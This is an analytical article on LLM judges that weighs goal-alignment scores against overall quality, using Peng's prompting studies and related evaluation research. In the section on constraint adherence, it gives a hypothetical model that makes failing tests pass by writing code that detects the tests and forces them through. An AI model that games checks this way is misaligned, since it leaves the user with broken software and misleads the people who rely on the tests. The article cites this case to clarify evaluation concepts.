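# Scoring Goal Alignment Separately from Overall Quality with an LLM Judge

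## What an LLM judge scores, and what one quality score leaves out

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares texts, usually ones another model wrote, using a rubric that a person supplied. Developers use these judges to compare models, prompts and product versions because human graders are slow and expensive. Many judges return a single score for overall quality. Some evaluators also ask for a goal alignment score, which measures how well the output serves the user's purpose in requesting it.

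Peng (2026), in *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, describes a case where the two scores differ, taken from a larger experiment on prompt writing. The topic was a "strategic penalty decision" in a business setting. A simple prompt, one short request with no further detail, produced a literary essay on the tension between legal and moral frameworks. A more detailed prompt, which named compliance officers as the readers and asked for a structured decision guide with precedents, produced a matrix with three tiers of severity and representative cases. According to Peng, the user needed a framework that practitioners could apply at once.

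An LLM judge scored both outputs from 1 to 5. The essay got 4 for overall quality and 2 for goal alignment, while the guide got 5 for both. Either score shows which prompt did better, but the gap is one point on overall quality and three on goal alignment. (Peng calls the goal-alignment gap two points, which contradicts the scores printed beside it.) A developer who saw only the essay's overall quality score would probably not revise the simple prompt.

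### How a judge arrives at a score

An LLM judge usually receives the prompt, one or more responses to it, and a rubric (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The guide's template for grading a single response contains the question, the response, and instructions to act as an expert evaluator, reason step by step, and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". That number combines three qualities, but nobody has specified their weights. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) reviews evidence that judges weight such criteria unequally and often conflate separate ones, such as fluency and relevance.

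A judge can score outputs one at a time or compare them in pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the method, describes the trade-off. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so comparing ten outputs with one another takes 45 comparisons. Scoring each output alone takes fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the evaluator changes the judge model. Either method can include a reference answer, which helps where the judge may not be able to work out the right answer itself, as in mathematics.

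Scoring responses separately can miss differences that direct comparison detects. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses both ways. When GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, the two responses tied in 59.8% of pairs, because it used only about twenty distinct values. Direct comparison left ties in 3.9%. Excluding each method's ties, separate scores agreed with the reference labels 75.2% of the time and direct comparison 81.1%.

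Pairwise comparison is limited as a measure of goal alignment because it doesn't record how well each output does. In the penalty case, a pairwise judge would have chosen the guide on both quality and purpose, and its verdicts would not have distinguished a one-point gap from a three-point gap. Detecting that both outputs fail the user also requires scoring each one on a scale with fixed meanings.

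Evaluators often average several scores into a composite. Peng's judge scored goal alignment and five other dimensions, and Peng averaged only the other five. For the specified prompts, those scores were 4.644 for task completion, 4.972 for structure, 4.017 for specificity, 4.467 for constraint adherence and 4.533 for overall quality, giving a composite of 4.527. The composite does not show that specificity scored lowest, and because it excludes goal alignment, an output can miss the user's purpose without directly lowering the composite.

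Putting the goal score into the average would not help much, because a strong score elsewhere can offset a failure. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, score advice from 0 to 3 on how far it advances the user's stated goal and, separately, on whether it recognises facts that rule out the obvious answer. They never average their scores. Substantive advice that ignores a deal-breaker could score 3 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and an average of 1.5 would make it look like middling advice with no serious fault.

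### Averages, spread and the size of a gap

Four statistics are common in this field. An average is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. The spread, or standard deviation, is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, even if one set is higher overall. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages of two sets of scores, divided by the typical spread within the sets.

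Peng's goal-alignment scores averaged 4.344 for simple prompts, with a spread of 0.825, and 4.606 for specified prompts, with a spread of 0.543. Dividing the 0.262 difference between the averages by the typical spread of about 0.70 gives a d of 0.374. The specified prompts scored higher by a little over a third of a typical spread, and the two groups' scores overlap a great deal.

Overall quality for the 180 outputs from simple prompts averaged 4.900, with a spread of 0.301. Since scores were whole numbers, 162 outputs must have scored 5 and 18 must have scored 4. The essay's 4 therefore put it in the bottom tenth. The lower score did reflect a problem, but few readers would recognise it as a warning because a 4 looks like a good mark.

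The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the essay's 2 for goal alignment. Peng counts 41 scores of 3 among the outputs from simple prompts, and with that many 3s, the published average and spread rule out any lower score. Peng's rubric also illustrates a 3 with a user who needed a decision framework and received a literary essay. The essay may have scored 3, which would make the "two points" in the text correct. Even then, the gap on goal alignment would be twice the gap on overall quality.

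### Goal alignment and its neighbours

The definition of goal alignment depends on the word "purpose", and people rarely have just one purpose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes between what a user wants from one exchange, the final goal behind it, and background standards that the user might never think to mention. Someone who asks for a fix to one bug wants that bug gone, probably wants the whole program to work, and would be annoyed to get the code back in a different programming language. A goal-alignment score mainly concerns the final goal, though a response that disregards the other two will seldom serve it.

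Goal alignment is similar to several familiar scores, most of all task completion. One of Peng's technical requests was to explain the molecular mechanisms of DNA to software engineers. The simple prompt produced a standard biology-textbook account, which completed the task of explaining DNA but scored only 3 for goal alignment. The specified prompt produced an account that compared DNA to class definitions and codons to function calls, and it scored 5.

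Constraint adherence covers only the explicit requirements in the prompt. Askell and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to edit code so that the tests don't fail. The model could meet that requirement by writing code that detects the tests and forces them to pass, which would leave the program as broken as before. Conversely, a briefing that runs fifty words over its limit breaks a requirement but may still be just what the reader needed.

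Topical relevance is an older idea from search engine research. *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025) treats it as the match between a document and a topic, whereas usefulness includes the user's needs, the outcome of the task and the actual benefit. In *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (2025), Dewan, Gautam and colleagues sort search results by both and find pages that score high on relevance but low on usefulness. Typically, the title matches the query, but the user clicks, finds little depth and leaves.

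A user can also be satisfied with a reply that doesn't serve their goal. Ariel and Laban imagine someone who has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. One reply offers reassurance and suggests turning to friends and family. The user may well feel better and rate it highly, but it doesn't tell them to claim unemployment benefit today. The goal isn't always practical, though. Someone who writes that they just need to vent wants sympathy, so a list of next steps would fail to serve their goal.

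The remaining quality is usefulness, which is what the output does for the user in practice. In scoring goal alignment, the judge predicts usefulness from the text alone. A reply to the person who lost their job might list the right steps in the right order but give last year's filing rules, so it would look well aligned with the goal but be useless when they applied for benefits. Ariel and Laban warn that their own scores do not establish whether advice is correct or safe. People also find usefulness hard to predict. On one set of search sessions that Dewan and colleagues use, outside annotators' ratings of usefulness correlated at only 0.35 with the searchers' own ratings.

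### Whether overall quality already includes usefulness

One objection to a separate goal score is that it counts usefulness twice, since judge prompts have named helpfulness from early on. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, came with a default instruction to consider "the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" of a response. Landesberg's 2026 prompt for a single quality score lists helpfulness first and defines it as whether the response addresses the user's request. If the judge follows these instructions, a good overall score already reflects usefulness.

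Some evidence supports the objection. Ariel and Laban measured how often 18 models offered comfort instead of substance when a situation called for an awkward truth. For 15 of those models, they could compare that rate with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation was −0.706, so models that people preferred overall tended to fail users' goals less often. A general measure of preference was therefore quite informative about goals, though it came from human voters and not from an LLM judge.

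But GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with one of the stronger Arena ratings, failed in this way in 17.0% of the test scenarios, and in 30.8% of those where the user calmly asked for something infeasible. A correlation across models is also weak evidence that a score is right for a single output. Across 5,000 prompts in Landesberg's data, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, but at only 0.27 after Landesberg removed the differences between prompts. Much of the agreement came from prompts on which all the candidates did well or all did badly. Likewise, a quality score could track how well different models serve users' goals and still misjudge an individual essay.

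The stronger reply to the objection is that a judge can weigh usefulness only if it knows the purpose of the request, and otherwise must assume whatever purpose seems most likely. The MT-Bench template for grading a single answer has slots for the question and the answer, but none for who is asking or why. The judge instructions in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) go further and define a helpful answer as one that "correctly responds to the prompt or follows the instructions". By that definition, an essay on penalties is a helpful response to a one-line request about penalties.

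Some evaluators give the judge information about the user. In *GTAlign* (2025), the judge prompt for a set of writing tasks includes the user's intent and notes that the assistant never saw it. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how such information can change a score. One LLM judge rated the safety of the same health and financial advice twice, once for a generic user and once with a profile of a particular user. For highly vulnerable users, the rating fell from 5 out of 7 to 3. For users with few vulnerabilities, it stayed at 5 or 6. The study concerns safety, not goals, and did not check the judge against human experts at scale, but the advice was identical both times, so the drop came from how the judge rated it.

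However, extra information does not always change a judge's performance. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that giving judges an explanation of the user's request consistently improved their accuracy on one set of prompts but made no significant difference on another.

All of this supports telling the judge the purpose, but it does not yet support adding a second score, because an evaluator could give the purpose to the overall-quality judge and keep one number. The penalty case doesn't show which remedy is better. Peng had no independent statement of what the user wanted, and for simple prompts the judge's instructions were to infer the most likely intent. If the judge marked the essay lower on goal alignment, it apparently did so because it was answering a different question, not because it knew more about the user. The goal-alignment rubric also described almost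 exactly this mismatch, which may have made it easy to spot.

A fairer test would start with purposes that users wrote down before any output existed. Judges would score the same outputs for overall quality and for goal alignment, each with and without the written purpose. The evaluator would then compare all four scores with whether the user could use the output and how many follow-up requests it took. Kempermann and colleagues' design already varies the information given to judges. If overall quality predicts these outcomes as well as goal alignment does when both judges know the purpose, the objection is right in substance and the remedy is a better-informed judge. A second score is justified only if goal alignment predicts something about the outcomes that an equally well-informed quality score does not.

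## Deciding whether a second score is needed: the experiments that used both

Scoring goal alignment takes an extra judgment for every output, so an evaluator needs a reason to expect it to change a decision. Three studies, all from March 2026, bear on whether it does. The Chinese study, which includes Peng's penalty case, covers 540 outputs. *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026) extended it to English and Japanese, for a total of 2,160 outputs. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026) then compared several prompt formats across 3,240 outputs from other models.

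Peng, a professor at Huizhou University, also founded and runs Huizhou Lateni AI Technology, the company whose prompting tool the studies test. In the format comparison, Peng declares this commercial interest and says that no independent party took part at any stage. The data are public, so others can recheck them.

### Opposite rankings in Chinese

The company's tool sorts a request under eight headings: what the user wants, why, for whom, when, where, by what method, how much, and in what tone. Peng wrote 60 tasks, 20 each in business, technical explanation and travel, and three prompts for each task. For one business task, the simple prompt was a one-sentence request for an analysis of competition in China's market for new energy vehicles. The specified prompt named senior car executives as the readers and required 2024 data, the market shares of the top five brands, Porter's Five Forces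 (a standard framework for analysing an industry) and about 2,000 words. The third prompt was a shortened specification in JSON, a data format meant for software.

The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi each answered every prompt. DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge. It scored the 180 outputs from each kind of prompt for goal alignment and for the five dimensions that make up Peng's composite.

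The specified prompts scored higher than the simple ones on goal alignment, 4.606 to 4.344 (d = 0.374), but lower on overall quality, 4.533 to 4.900 (d = 0.801). Whether a developer would switch from the simple prompts to the specified ones therefore depends on which score they use. The JSON prompts came last on both scores.

The published averages, spreads and counts of 3s fit only one distribution of goal scores. Simple prompts received 103 scores of 5, 36 of 4 and 41 of 3. Specified prompts received 114 scores of 5, 61 of 4 and five of 3. The number of perfect scores rose only slightly, and most of the gain came from having far fewer 3s.

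Those counts also show an error in Peng's p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the kind of prompt had no effect. Peng reports 0.006 and calls the test two-sided, meaning it allows for a difference in either direction. But a two-sided test on the counts gives about 0.012, and 0.006 is the one-sided value. Peng reports 0.013 for the same comparison in the three-language study. Both 0.012 and 0.013 are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the test treats the outputs in each group as independent even though they come from only 60 tasks.

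The result also depends heavily on the kind of task. Specified prompts raised goal alignment from 3.817 to 4.500 in business (d = 0.895) and from 4.417 to 4.783 in technical explanation (d = 0.600). In travel they lowered it from 4.800 to 4.533 (d = −0.547), so the simple prompts scored higher there on both goal alignment and quality.

Peng attributes the pattern to how many purposes a request could have. A one-line request to analyse the online education market could come from an investor, a student or someone running a school, and each would need a different document. Someone who asks for a Tokyo itinerary nearly always wants a few days of popular sights with practical tips, so adding requirements mostly gives the output more ways to fall short.

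This explanation is reasonable, and other results support part of it. Simple business prompts also had the lowest goal alignment of the three kinds of task in English and Japanese, and in the format comparison, which used different models. But the same judge produced all of those scores, and it had to infer what a business user wanted. Peng's example is an executive who "likely wants actionable analysis, not a general overview". A judge with that assumption will give overviews lower scores whether or not the actual user wanted one.

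### Simple prompts had no constraints to break

Peng argues that the simple prompts' lead on the quality scores is spurious because of how constraint adherence was scored. All 180 outputs from simple prompts scored 5 on it because those prompts set no requirements to break. Outputs from the specified prompts, which did set requirements, averaged 4.467. Including constraint adherence in the composite average therefore favors prompts that set fewer requirements.

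The problem affects any comparison between prompts that set different numbers of requirements. Peng recommends checking that the prompts contain comparable constraints before comparing their scores. An evaluator who can't make the constraints comparable should leave constraint adherence out of the composite score.

Leaving it out of Peng's composite doesn't change the ranking, though. The other four scores are task completion, structure, specificity and overall quality, in that order:

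- Simple prompts: (4.983 + 4.994 + 4.311 + 4.900) ÷ 4 = 4.797
- Specified prompts: (4.644 + 4.972 + 4.017 + 4.533) ÷ 4 = 4.542

The gap falls from 0.311 to about 0.256, or by 18%. Peng calls this reduction substantial, which is hard to reconcile with its size. If we instead keep constraint adherence but give both groups the specified prompts' score of 4.467, the gap falls to 0.204, or by about a third. On either calculation, most of the simple prompts' lead comes from the other scores.

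Constraints could still have influenced those other scores indirectly. A judge needs the prompt to score constraint adherence, so it probably had the same long list of requirements when it scored overall quality. An analysis that left out one of the five requested brands might have lost a mark on both constraint adherence and overall quality. Task completion has a similar problem, since a one-sentence task is easier to complete than a page of instructions.

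Peng suggests that LLM judges may instead prefer the shorter, more polished texts that simple prompts tend to produce. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by having the judge score the overall quality of every output while showing it the same one-sentence task each time. If the outputs from specified prompts still scored lower, the long list of requirements would not be the reason.

### English and Japanese

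For the three-language study, Peng translated and adapted the tasks and added a fourth kind of prompt, which the company's tool expanded from the one-line request. The Chinese results for the original three kinds of prompt match the Chinese study's to the third decimal place because they are largely the same data, so they don't count as a replication. The three-language study reports the composite instead of overall quality on its own, so the comparison below is between the composite and goal alignment.

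Simple prompts scored higher than specified prompts on both measures in English and Japanese. In English, their composite score was 4.126 against 2.899, and their goal alignment score was 4.489 against 4.228. In Japanese, their composite score was 4.699 against 4.170, and their goal alignment score was 4.639 against 4.439. The differences in goal alignment were statistically significant in both languages. An evaluator working in either language would have made the same choice without the second score.

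The averages by language and kind of task show how limited the reversal is:

| Language | Tasks | Composite, simple | Composite, specified | Goal alignment, simple | Goal alignment, specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Business | 4.777 | 4.370 | 3.817 | 4.500 |
| Chinese | Technical | 4.880 | 4.647 | 4.417 | 4.783 |
| Chinese | Travel | 4.857 | 4.563 | 4.800 | 4.533 |
| English | Business | 4.357 | 2.440 | 3.883 | 3.733 |
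| English | Technical | 4.727 | 3.790 | 4.600 | 4.583 |
| English | Travel | 3.293 | 2.467 | 4.983 | 4.367 |
| Japanese | Business | 4.610 | 4.260 | 4.417 | 4.383 |
| Japanese | Technical | 4.750 | 3.907 | 4.817 | 4.283 |
| Japanese | Travel | 4.737 | 4.343 | 4.683 | 4.650 |

Simple prompts have the higher composite score in all nine rows. Goal alignment gives the opposite result in two, Chinese business and Chinese technical tasks. In several other rows the goal alignment difference is close to zero, so it does little to confirm the composite result.

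Comparing every pair of prompt types gives a similar result. Four types make six pairs in each of the three languages, and the composite and goal alignment scores put sixteen of the eighteen pairs in the same order. Both exceptions are in Chinese, where the specified and tool-expanded prompts score higher than the simple ones on goal alignment but not on the composite. The goal alignment difference between tool-expanded and simple prompts is just short of significance (p = 0.055).

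The English travel row is the most puzzling. Simple prompts there averaged 4.983 out of 5 for goal alignment but only 3.293 on the composite. If constraint adherence was again 5 throughout, the other four quality scores averaged about 2.87. It seems unlikely that travel guides of such low quality would serve their readers almost perfectly.

Peng attributes the low English composites of the specified prompts mainly to their labelled headings, which models may have treated as a form to fill in. Simple prompts have no headings, so this can't explain their score of 3.293. Peng also describes the row as a case of an inflated composite, although it is the lowest composite that simple prompts received in the table. A fault in one batch of outputs or scores would produce the same pattern, and the released data could be checked for one.

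For English travel, the judge gave poor marks for quality to outputs that it thought met the purpose very well. Even if these scores are sound, they show the reverse of the failure that a goal score is meant to catch, which is a good-quality output that misses its purpose.

### Other models and prompt formats

The format comparison used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in versions dated between August 2024 and May 2025. Peng kept the four kinds of prompt from the three-language study and added two popular templates, CO-STAR and RISEN. CO-STAR asks for context, objective, style, tone, audience and response format. RISEN asks for a role, instructions, steps, an end goal and limits on scope. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge again, but this time it wasn't scoring its own outputs.

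Averaged over all models and languages, goal alignment was 4.463 for simple prompts, 4.683 for hand-written specifications in the company's format, 4.930 for tool-expanded specifications, 4.978 for CO-STAR and 4.983 for RISEN.

In English, however, the hand-written specifications again scored below the simple prompts with every model: 4.483 against 4.650 for Claude, 4.317 against 4.400 for GPT-4o, and 3.950 against 4.450 for Gemini. The averages across the three models were 4.250 and 4.500. The three-language study had found 4.228 and 4.489 with entirely different models, which suggests that the cause is the hand-written English prompts or how the judge scores them. CO-STAR, RISEN and the tool-expanded prompts all averaged above 4.9 in English, so the language itself is not the problem.

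The format comparison can't show whether quality and goal alignment disagree, because Peng dropped the composite from it. Peng's stated reason is that earlier composites were high for both simple and specified prompts. That describes the Chinese results reasonably well, but the English composites for specified prompts were 2.899 (hand-written) and 3.482 (tool-expanded). Without the composite, the comparison also can't show whether those odd English scores would recur with other models.

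The goal scores also reached the top of the scale. Each format had 540 outputs, and RISEN's average of 4.983 means its outputs lost nine points in total, so at least 531 of them scored 5. Peng's statistical test showed that the three leading formats were equivalent to within 0.2 points, but averages that all lie between 4.93 and 5 can't differ by more than 0.07. One format could be clearly better for users without the difference showing in this score, which Peng names as the study's main limitation.

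Switching from simple to tool-expanded prompts raised Gemini's goal alignment by an average of 1.006 and Claude's by 0.217. But Claude already averaged 4.778 with simple prompts, so the ceiling limited its possible gain to 0.222. This also complicates Peng's suggestion that a written specification compensates for a model that is worse at guessing what the user means.

### Different standards for different prompts

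The most serious weakness in the Chinese and three-language studies is that the judge did not score all the outputs against the same goal. It guessed the goal behind a simple prompt, but checked the output of a specified prompt against the written requirements. Peng withheld the prompt-type labels, but the judge still saw the prompts, and a one-sentence request is easy to recognise.

This could bias the comparison in either direction. A judge that infers the goal from a vague request may settle on one that the output happens to meet, which would raise the scores of simple prompts. Peng offers this kind of explanation for the travel results. But a written specification gives the model the same list that the judge will later check, which would raise the scores of specified prompts. Peng acknowledges that this may explain part of the specified prompts' advantage.

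The 0.262 difference in the Chinese study therefore reflects changes in both the outputs and the standard used to judge them, and the published averages can't separate the two. The usual remedy is to write a description of the user's purpose, called a goal card, before any output exists and give it to the judge with every output.

The format comparison may have fixed part of this. Peng states that the judge received the original task description with each output, so outputs from all six kinds of prompt would be judged by the same standard. But Peng also lists as a limitation that the judge scored structured prompts against their fuller specifications. The judge's comments on some of GPT-4o's Japanese outputs also mention missing items that the long prompt had explicitly requested. It's unclear which account is right.

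The judge in that study also read only the first 8,000 characters of each output, roughly 1,300 English words, although Peng designed the tasks to produce between 500 and 3,000 words. Chinese text fits much more content into 8,000 characters, so the cut-off would have affected English outputs most. If a report was cut off halfway, the judge couldn't assess whether the recommendations at the end were useful.

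### The judge and the settings

In the Chinese study, DeepSeek-V3 scored its own outputs and gave them very high goal alignment scores, averaging 4.933 for simple prompts and 5.000 for specified ones. The averages were 4.150 and 4.483 for Qwen-Max, and 3.950 and 4.333 for Kimi. Peng takes this as a sign of substantial bias. Removing DeepSeek's outputs makes the specified prompts' advantage larger, with averages of 4.050 for simple prompts and 4.408 for specified ones (d = 0.501), so DeepSeek's bias towards its own outputs doesn't explain the reversal.

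The high scores don't establish favouritism either, because DeepSeek may have written the best outputs. Having other judges score the same texts would help settle this. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes such a check. Its three judges all gave Mistral-Large-3 the highest scores for factual correctness, and the comparison found no significant sign that any judge favoured its own model. Peng's studies had only one judge. In the three-language study, DeepSeek also expanded the one-line requests into the longer prompts that it later judged.

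The two papers give different accounts of how the models produced the Chinese outputs. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and at 0 a model gives nearly the same answer each time. Peng reports a temperature of 0 for all prompts in the Chinese study, but 0.7 for simple prompts and 0 for the rest in the three-language study, even though the Chinese data are largely the same in both. If 0.7 is correct, random variation may account for some of the wider spread in the simple prompts' goal scores. The papers also name different versions of Kimi.

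Which model did the judging is uncertain. Peng calls it DeepSeek-V3 and says the name used to request it from DeepSeek's servers is "deepseek-chat". According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), that name had pointed to a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, since 1 December 2025. The company planned to withdraw the name on 24 July 2026, so anyone who wants to repeat the scoring will need another way to run the judge.

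*Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, argues that validation applies to the whole combination of judge version, prompt, rubric, scale and settings, so these details matter when comparing studies. Specified prompts scored 4.606 in the Chinese study, and RISEN prompts scored 4.983 in the format comparison. The models, the languages and what the judge saw all differed, so the higher score doesn't show that RISEN is the better format.

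### Follow-up prompts and user surveys

When two scores disagree, an evaluator needs a third measure to decide which to believe. Peng proposes counting the follow-up prompts a user needs before the output is usable. In one business task, the simple prompt asked for an experiment on psychological training for firefighters and produced a generic template. The specified prompt gave the team's size, the session schedule, the budget and the psychological scales to use, and its output included a budget breakdown and a sample size calculation. According to Peng, the template needed five follow-ups, while the specified version needed none.

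Across the Chinese study, the number of follow-ups correlated with goal alignment at −0.67, so outputs with higher goal scores needed fewer of them. This looks like good support for the second score, but the two measures overlap by design. Peng's rubric defines a 5 as usable without further prompting and a 2 as needing three or more follow-ups. A judge that follows the rubric is already estimating the number of follow-ups. (It didn't always follow it closely: the firefighter template scored 3, although five follow-ups should have made it a 2.)

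The counts are also annotations of the experiment's outputs, not records of people trying to use those outputs. Deciding whether a second score is needed also requires the correlation between overall quality and the same counts. A correlation of −0.65 would mean that overall quality predicts follow-ups about as well as goal alignment does, while one close to zero would make the case for scoring goal alignment separately much stronger.

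In the Chinese study, Peng also surveyed 20 people who already used the company's tool. On average, they recalled typically needing 3.33 follow-ups before adopting it and said they now needed 1.13, a fall of 66.1%. The first average excludes two people who had rarely used AI before.

The answer options favour that result. Respondents could choose zero for the period after the tool, but the lowest option for the period before it was "1–2 rounds", so someone who had never needed a follow-up in the earlier period couldn't say so. The survey also relied on the memory of people who had chosen to use the product. The reported shares by occupation, such as 54.5% in education and research, are inconsistent with a sample of 20 people, though they would fit 22.

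For the format comparison, Peng asked 50 people to bring a real task and try it in the AI model they normally used. They first submitted a one-sentence request, then the tool's expanded version, then the expanded version with their own edits, each in a new chat. Average satisfaction rose from 3.16 out of 5 to 3.66 and then 4.04. Reported rounds of interaction fell from 4.05 without the tool to 1.62 with it.

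Every participant went through the three steps in the same order. By the third attempt, they had seen two answers to their question and had thought harder about what they wanted, which would probably raise satisfaction with any tool. Peng calls this a fundamental limitation. The participants came through personal networks and social media, and 64% of them worked in technology or engineering. Some mistook the expanded prompt for the finished output, which may have lowered its ratings.

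Both surveys measure whether people like the tool. They don't test the goal score, because the results don't pair people's answers with a judge's scores for the same outputs. Adding those scores would take little extra work. Peng's 50 participants produced and rated up to 150 outputs, so a judge could have scored each one for overall quality and goal alignment, and Peng could then have checked which score was closer to the user's own rating.

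### When a second score is worth its cost

Peng's goal score uses its own judge prompt, so scoring 2,160 outputs takes 2,160 more judgments. Writing down the purpose of each task takes more human effort. That effort grows with the number of tasks, not outputs, so sixty goal cards would have covered the whole three-language study.

A second score is most useful for requests that could serve several purposes and whose actual purpose someone can state. Business analysis fits this description, and simple prompts had their lowest goal scores there. If nobody can state the purpose, the second score mostly reflects the judge's guess, and the money would be better spent interviewing a few users. If the purpose is obvious from the request, as with most travel itineraries, the overall quality score probably covers it. The second score's usefulness also depends on the generating model. On simple Chinese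 prompts, Claude scored 4.700 for goal alignment and Gemini 3.717, so Gemini's outputs showed much more misalignment.

In most cases, a small trial can show whether a second score is needed. The evaluator scores a sample for both goal alignment and overall quality, using the same statement of purpose for every version of a task, and checks whether the second score would change the choice of prompt or model. The sample size depends on the smallest difference that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly 15.7 ÷ d² independent outputs, where d is the difference in standard deviations. Detecting a difference as large as the one in Peng's Chinese business tasks would take about 20 outputs per version, and detecting one as large as the overall Chinese difference would take about 112.

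If both scores lead to the same choice throughout the trial, the evaluator can drop the goal score and check again when the tasks or the model change. If they lead to different choices, someone who knows the purpose should read the outputs behind the disagreement before acting on either score. In Peng's English travel results, for example, the goal score was 4.983 and the composite was 3.293. That gap could mean that the composite missed something useful, or that one of the numbers is wrong.

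The evaluator should also use the trial to check how many outputs receive the top goal score. If nearly all do, as with RISEN, they will need a finer scale or direct comparisons between outputs before using the goal score in the full evaluation.

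## Fixing the goal before any output is scored

Two goal scores are comparable only if the judge measured both outputs against the same purpose. Peng's first two studies did not meet this condition. If a judge scores one overview of the online education market as if it were for a student and the next as if it were for an investor, it might give the first a 5 and the second a 2, even if the two are equally good.

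Other differences in what the judge sees can change a score. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports that judges rated the same answer differently when they also saw other models' answers. Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the other answers were all correct and lower ratings when they were all wrong, while other judges did the opposite. The evaluator therefore needs to settle the goal before scoring and show every judge the same goal text with every output.

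### Where the goal can come from

The user's own statement of the goal is the best source, provided the evaluator collects it before the user sees any output. Its main weakness is that users leave things out. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that infers a scholar's interests from papers the scholar selects. One early tester said the resulting profile captured "exactly what I have in mind but haven't expressed".

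Follow-up questions can draw out what the user left unsaid. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) require that a good follow-up question matter to the request and that its answer change what a good response would contain. If someone asks whether coffee is good for them, "Do you have hypertension?" meets both conditions.

When the user isn't available, an evaluator who knows the setting can write a goal card, perhaps starting from a model's draft. In Peng's 50-person study, 82% of participants changed at most two of the eight fields that the company's tool had drafted from their one-line request. Drafts evidently save work, but people tend to accept a plausible default, so this figure doesn't show that the drafts were right. In Peng's first study, the model was instructed to act as a business analyst and project manager when drafting, which Peng acknowledges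 may have biased the drafts towards business purposes.

Letting the judge infer the goal takes the least work but is the least reliable option. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on 1,000 user votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 read each prompt and the two competing answers, then wrote a likely context for the request. With this context, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in predicting the user's vote rose from 72.0% to 77.1%, while Llama 3 70B's rose only from 77.8% to 78.8%.

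When GPT-4 also saw the vote before writing the context, the two judges reached 85.8% and 89.2%. Some of that gain may come from real information about the user that the prompt lacked. But a context written by a model that knows the winner can simply describe the winner. An evaluator who writes down the purpose after reading the outputs runs the same risk.

### Contextualized Evaluations

Malaviya and colleagues first measured how often benchmark queries leave the user's needs open. GPT-4o sorted 3,580 queries from five datasets, with more than one label allowed per query. It labelled 76% open-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete and 2% ambiguous. A second count is more useful here, because an open-ended query can still have an obvious purpose. Three different models all classified 1,881 queries (53%) as needing more context for a good response.

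The models then generated that context as follow-up questions, about nine per query, each with a set of possible answers. GPT-4o picked one answer to each question so that the answers were consistent with each other. When 251 people checked a sample covering 154 queries, they found about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

Three pairs of models, all from 2024, answered the queries, and judges chose the better response in each pair or declared a tie. In the first setting, nobody saw the context. In the second, only the judges saw it, so the responses were the same as in the first. In the third, the answering models saw it too. Five LLMs, never including the two being compared, judged the responses to every query, and three people judged each of 100 queries per pair and setting. The table gives the percentage of queries that each model won by majority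 vote, and the rest were ties.

| Pair | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for models and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini-1.5-Flash | LLMs | 39.1 / 53.0 | 53.7 / 46.0 | 68.1 / 31.8 |
| GPT-4o / Gemini-1.5-Flash | People | 40.2 / 48.8 | 40.9 / 50.5 | 52.8 / 33.0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet / Llama-3.1-405B | LLMs | 47.4 / 47.1 | 44.9 / 54.6 | 75.3 / 24.5 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet / Llama-3.1-405B | People | 58.8 / 37.5 | 45.9 / 36.5 | 55.6 / 24.4 |
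| Gemma-2-27B / Jamba-1.5-Large | LLMs | 55.2 / 39.2 | 46.7 / 52.9 | 63.9 / 35.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B / Jamba-1.5-Large | People | 38.8 / 54.1 | 36.7 / 50.0 | 49.4 / 34.5 |

The middle column isolates the effect of context on the judges. LLM judges switched their preference from Gemini to GPT-4o when they saw the context, even though the responses were identical. They also changed their favourite in the other two pairs, although Claude and Llama had been almost level. Human judges kept the same favourite in all three pairs.

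The human result is uncertain because it rests on few queries. For the first pair, the percentages include only the queries that had a majority, which were 82 without context and 93 with it. If we treat these as separate samples, the margin of error on the change is about 15 points either way, so the human data are just about compatible with a shift as large as the LLM judges' 14.6 points.

Context also made judges agree more, measured by the average share who sided with the majority on a query. Agreement among LLM judges rose by 8 to 11 points when only the judges saw the context, and by 3 to 11 points when the answering models saw it too. Human agreement rose by 3 to 9 points, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. With context, both kinds of judge cited surface features such as style and length less often when explaining their choices.

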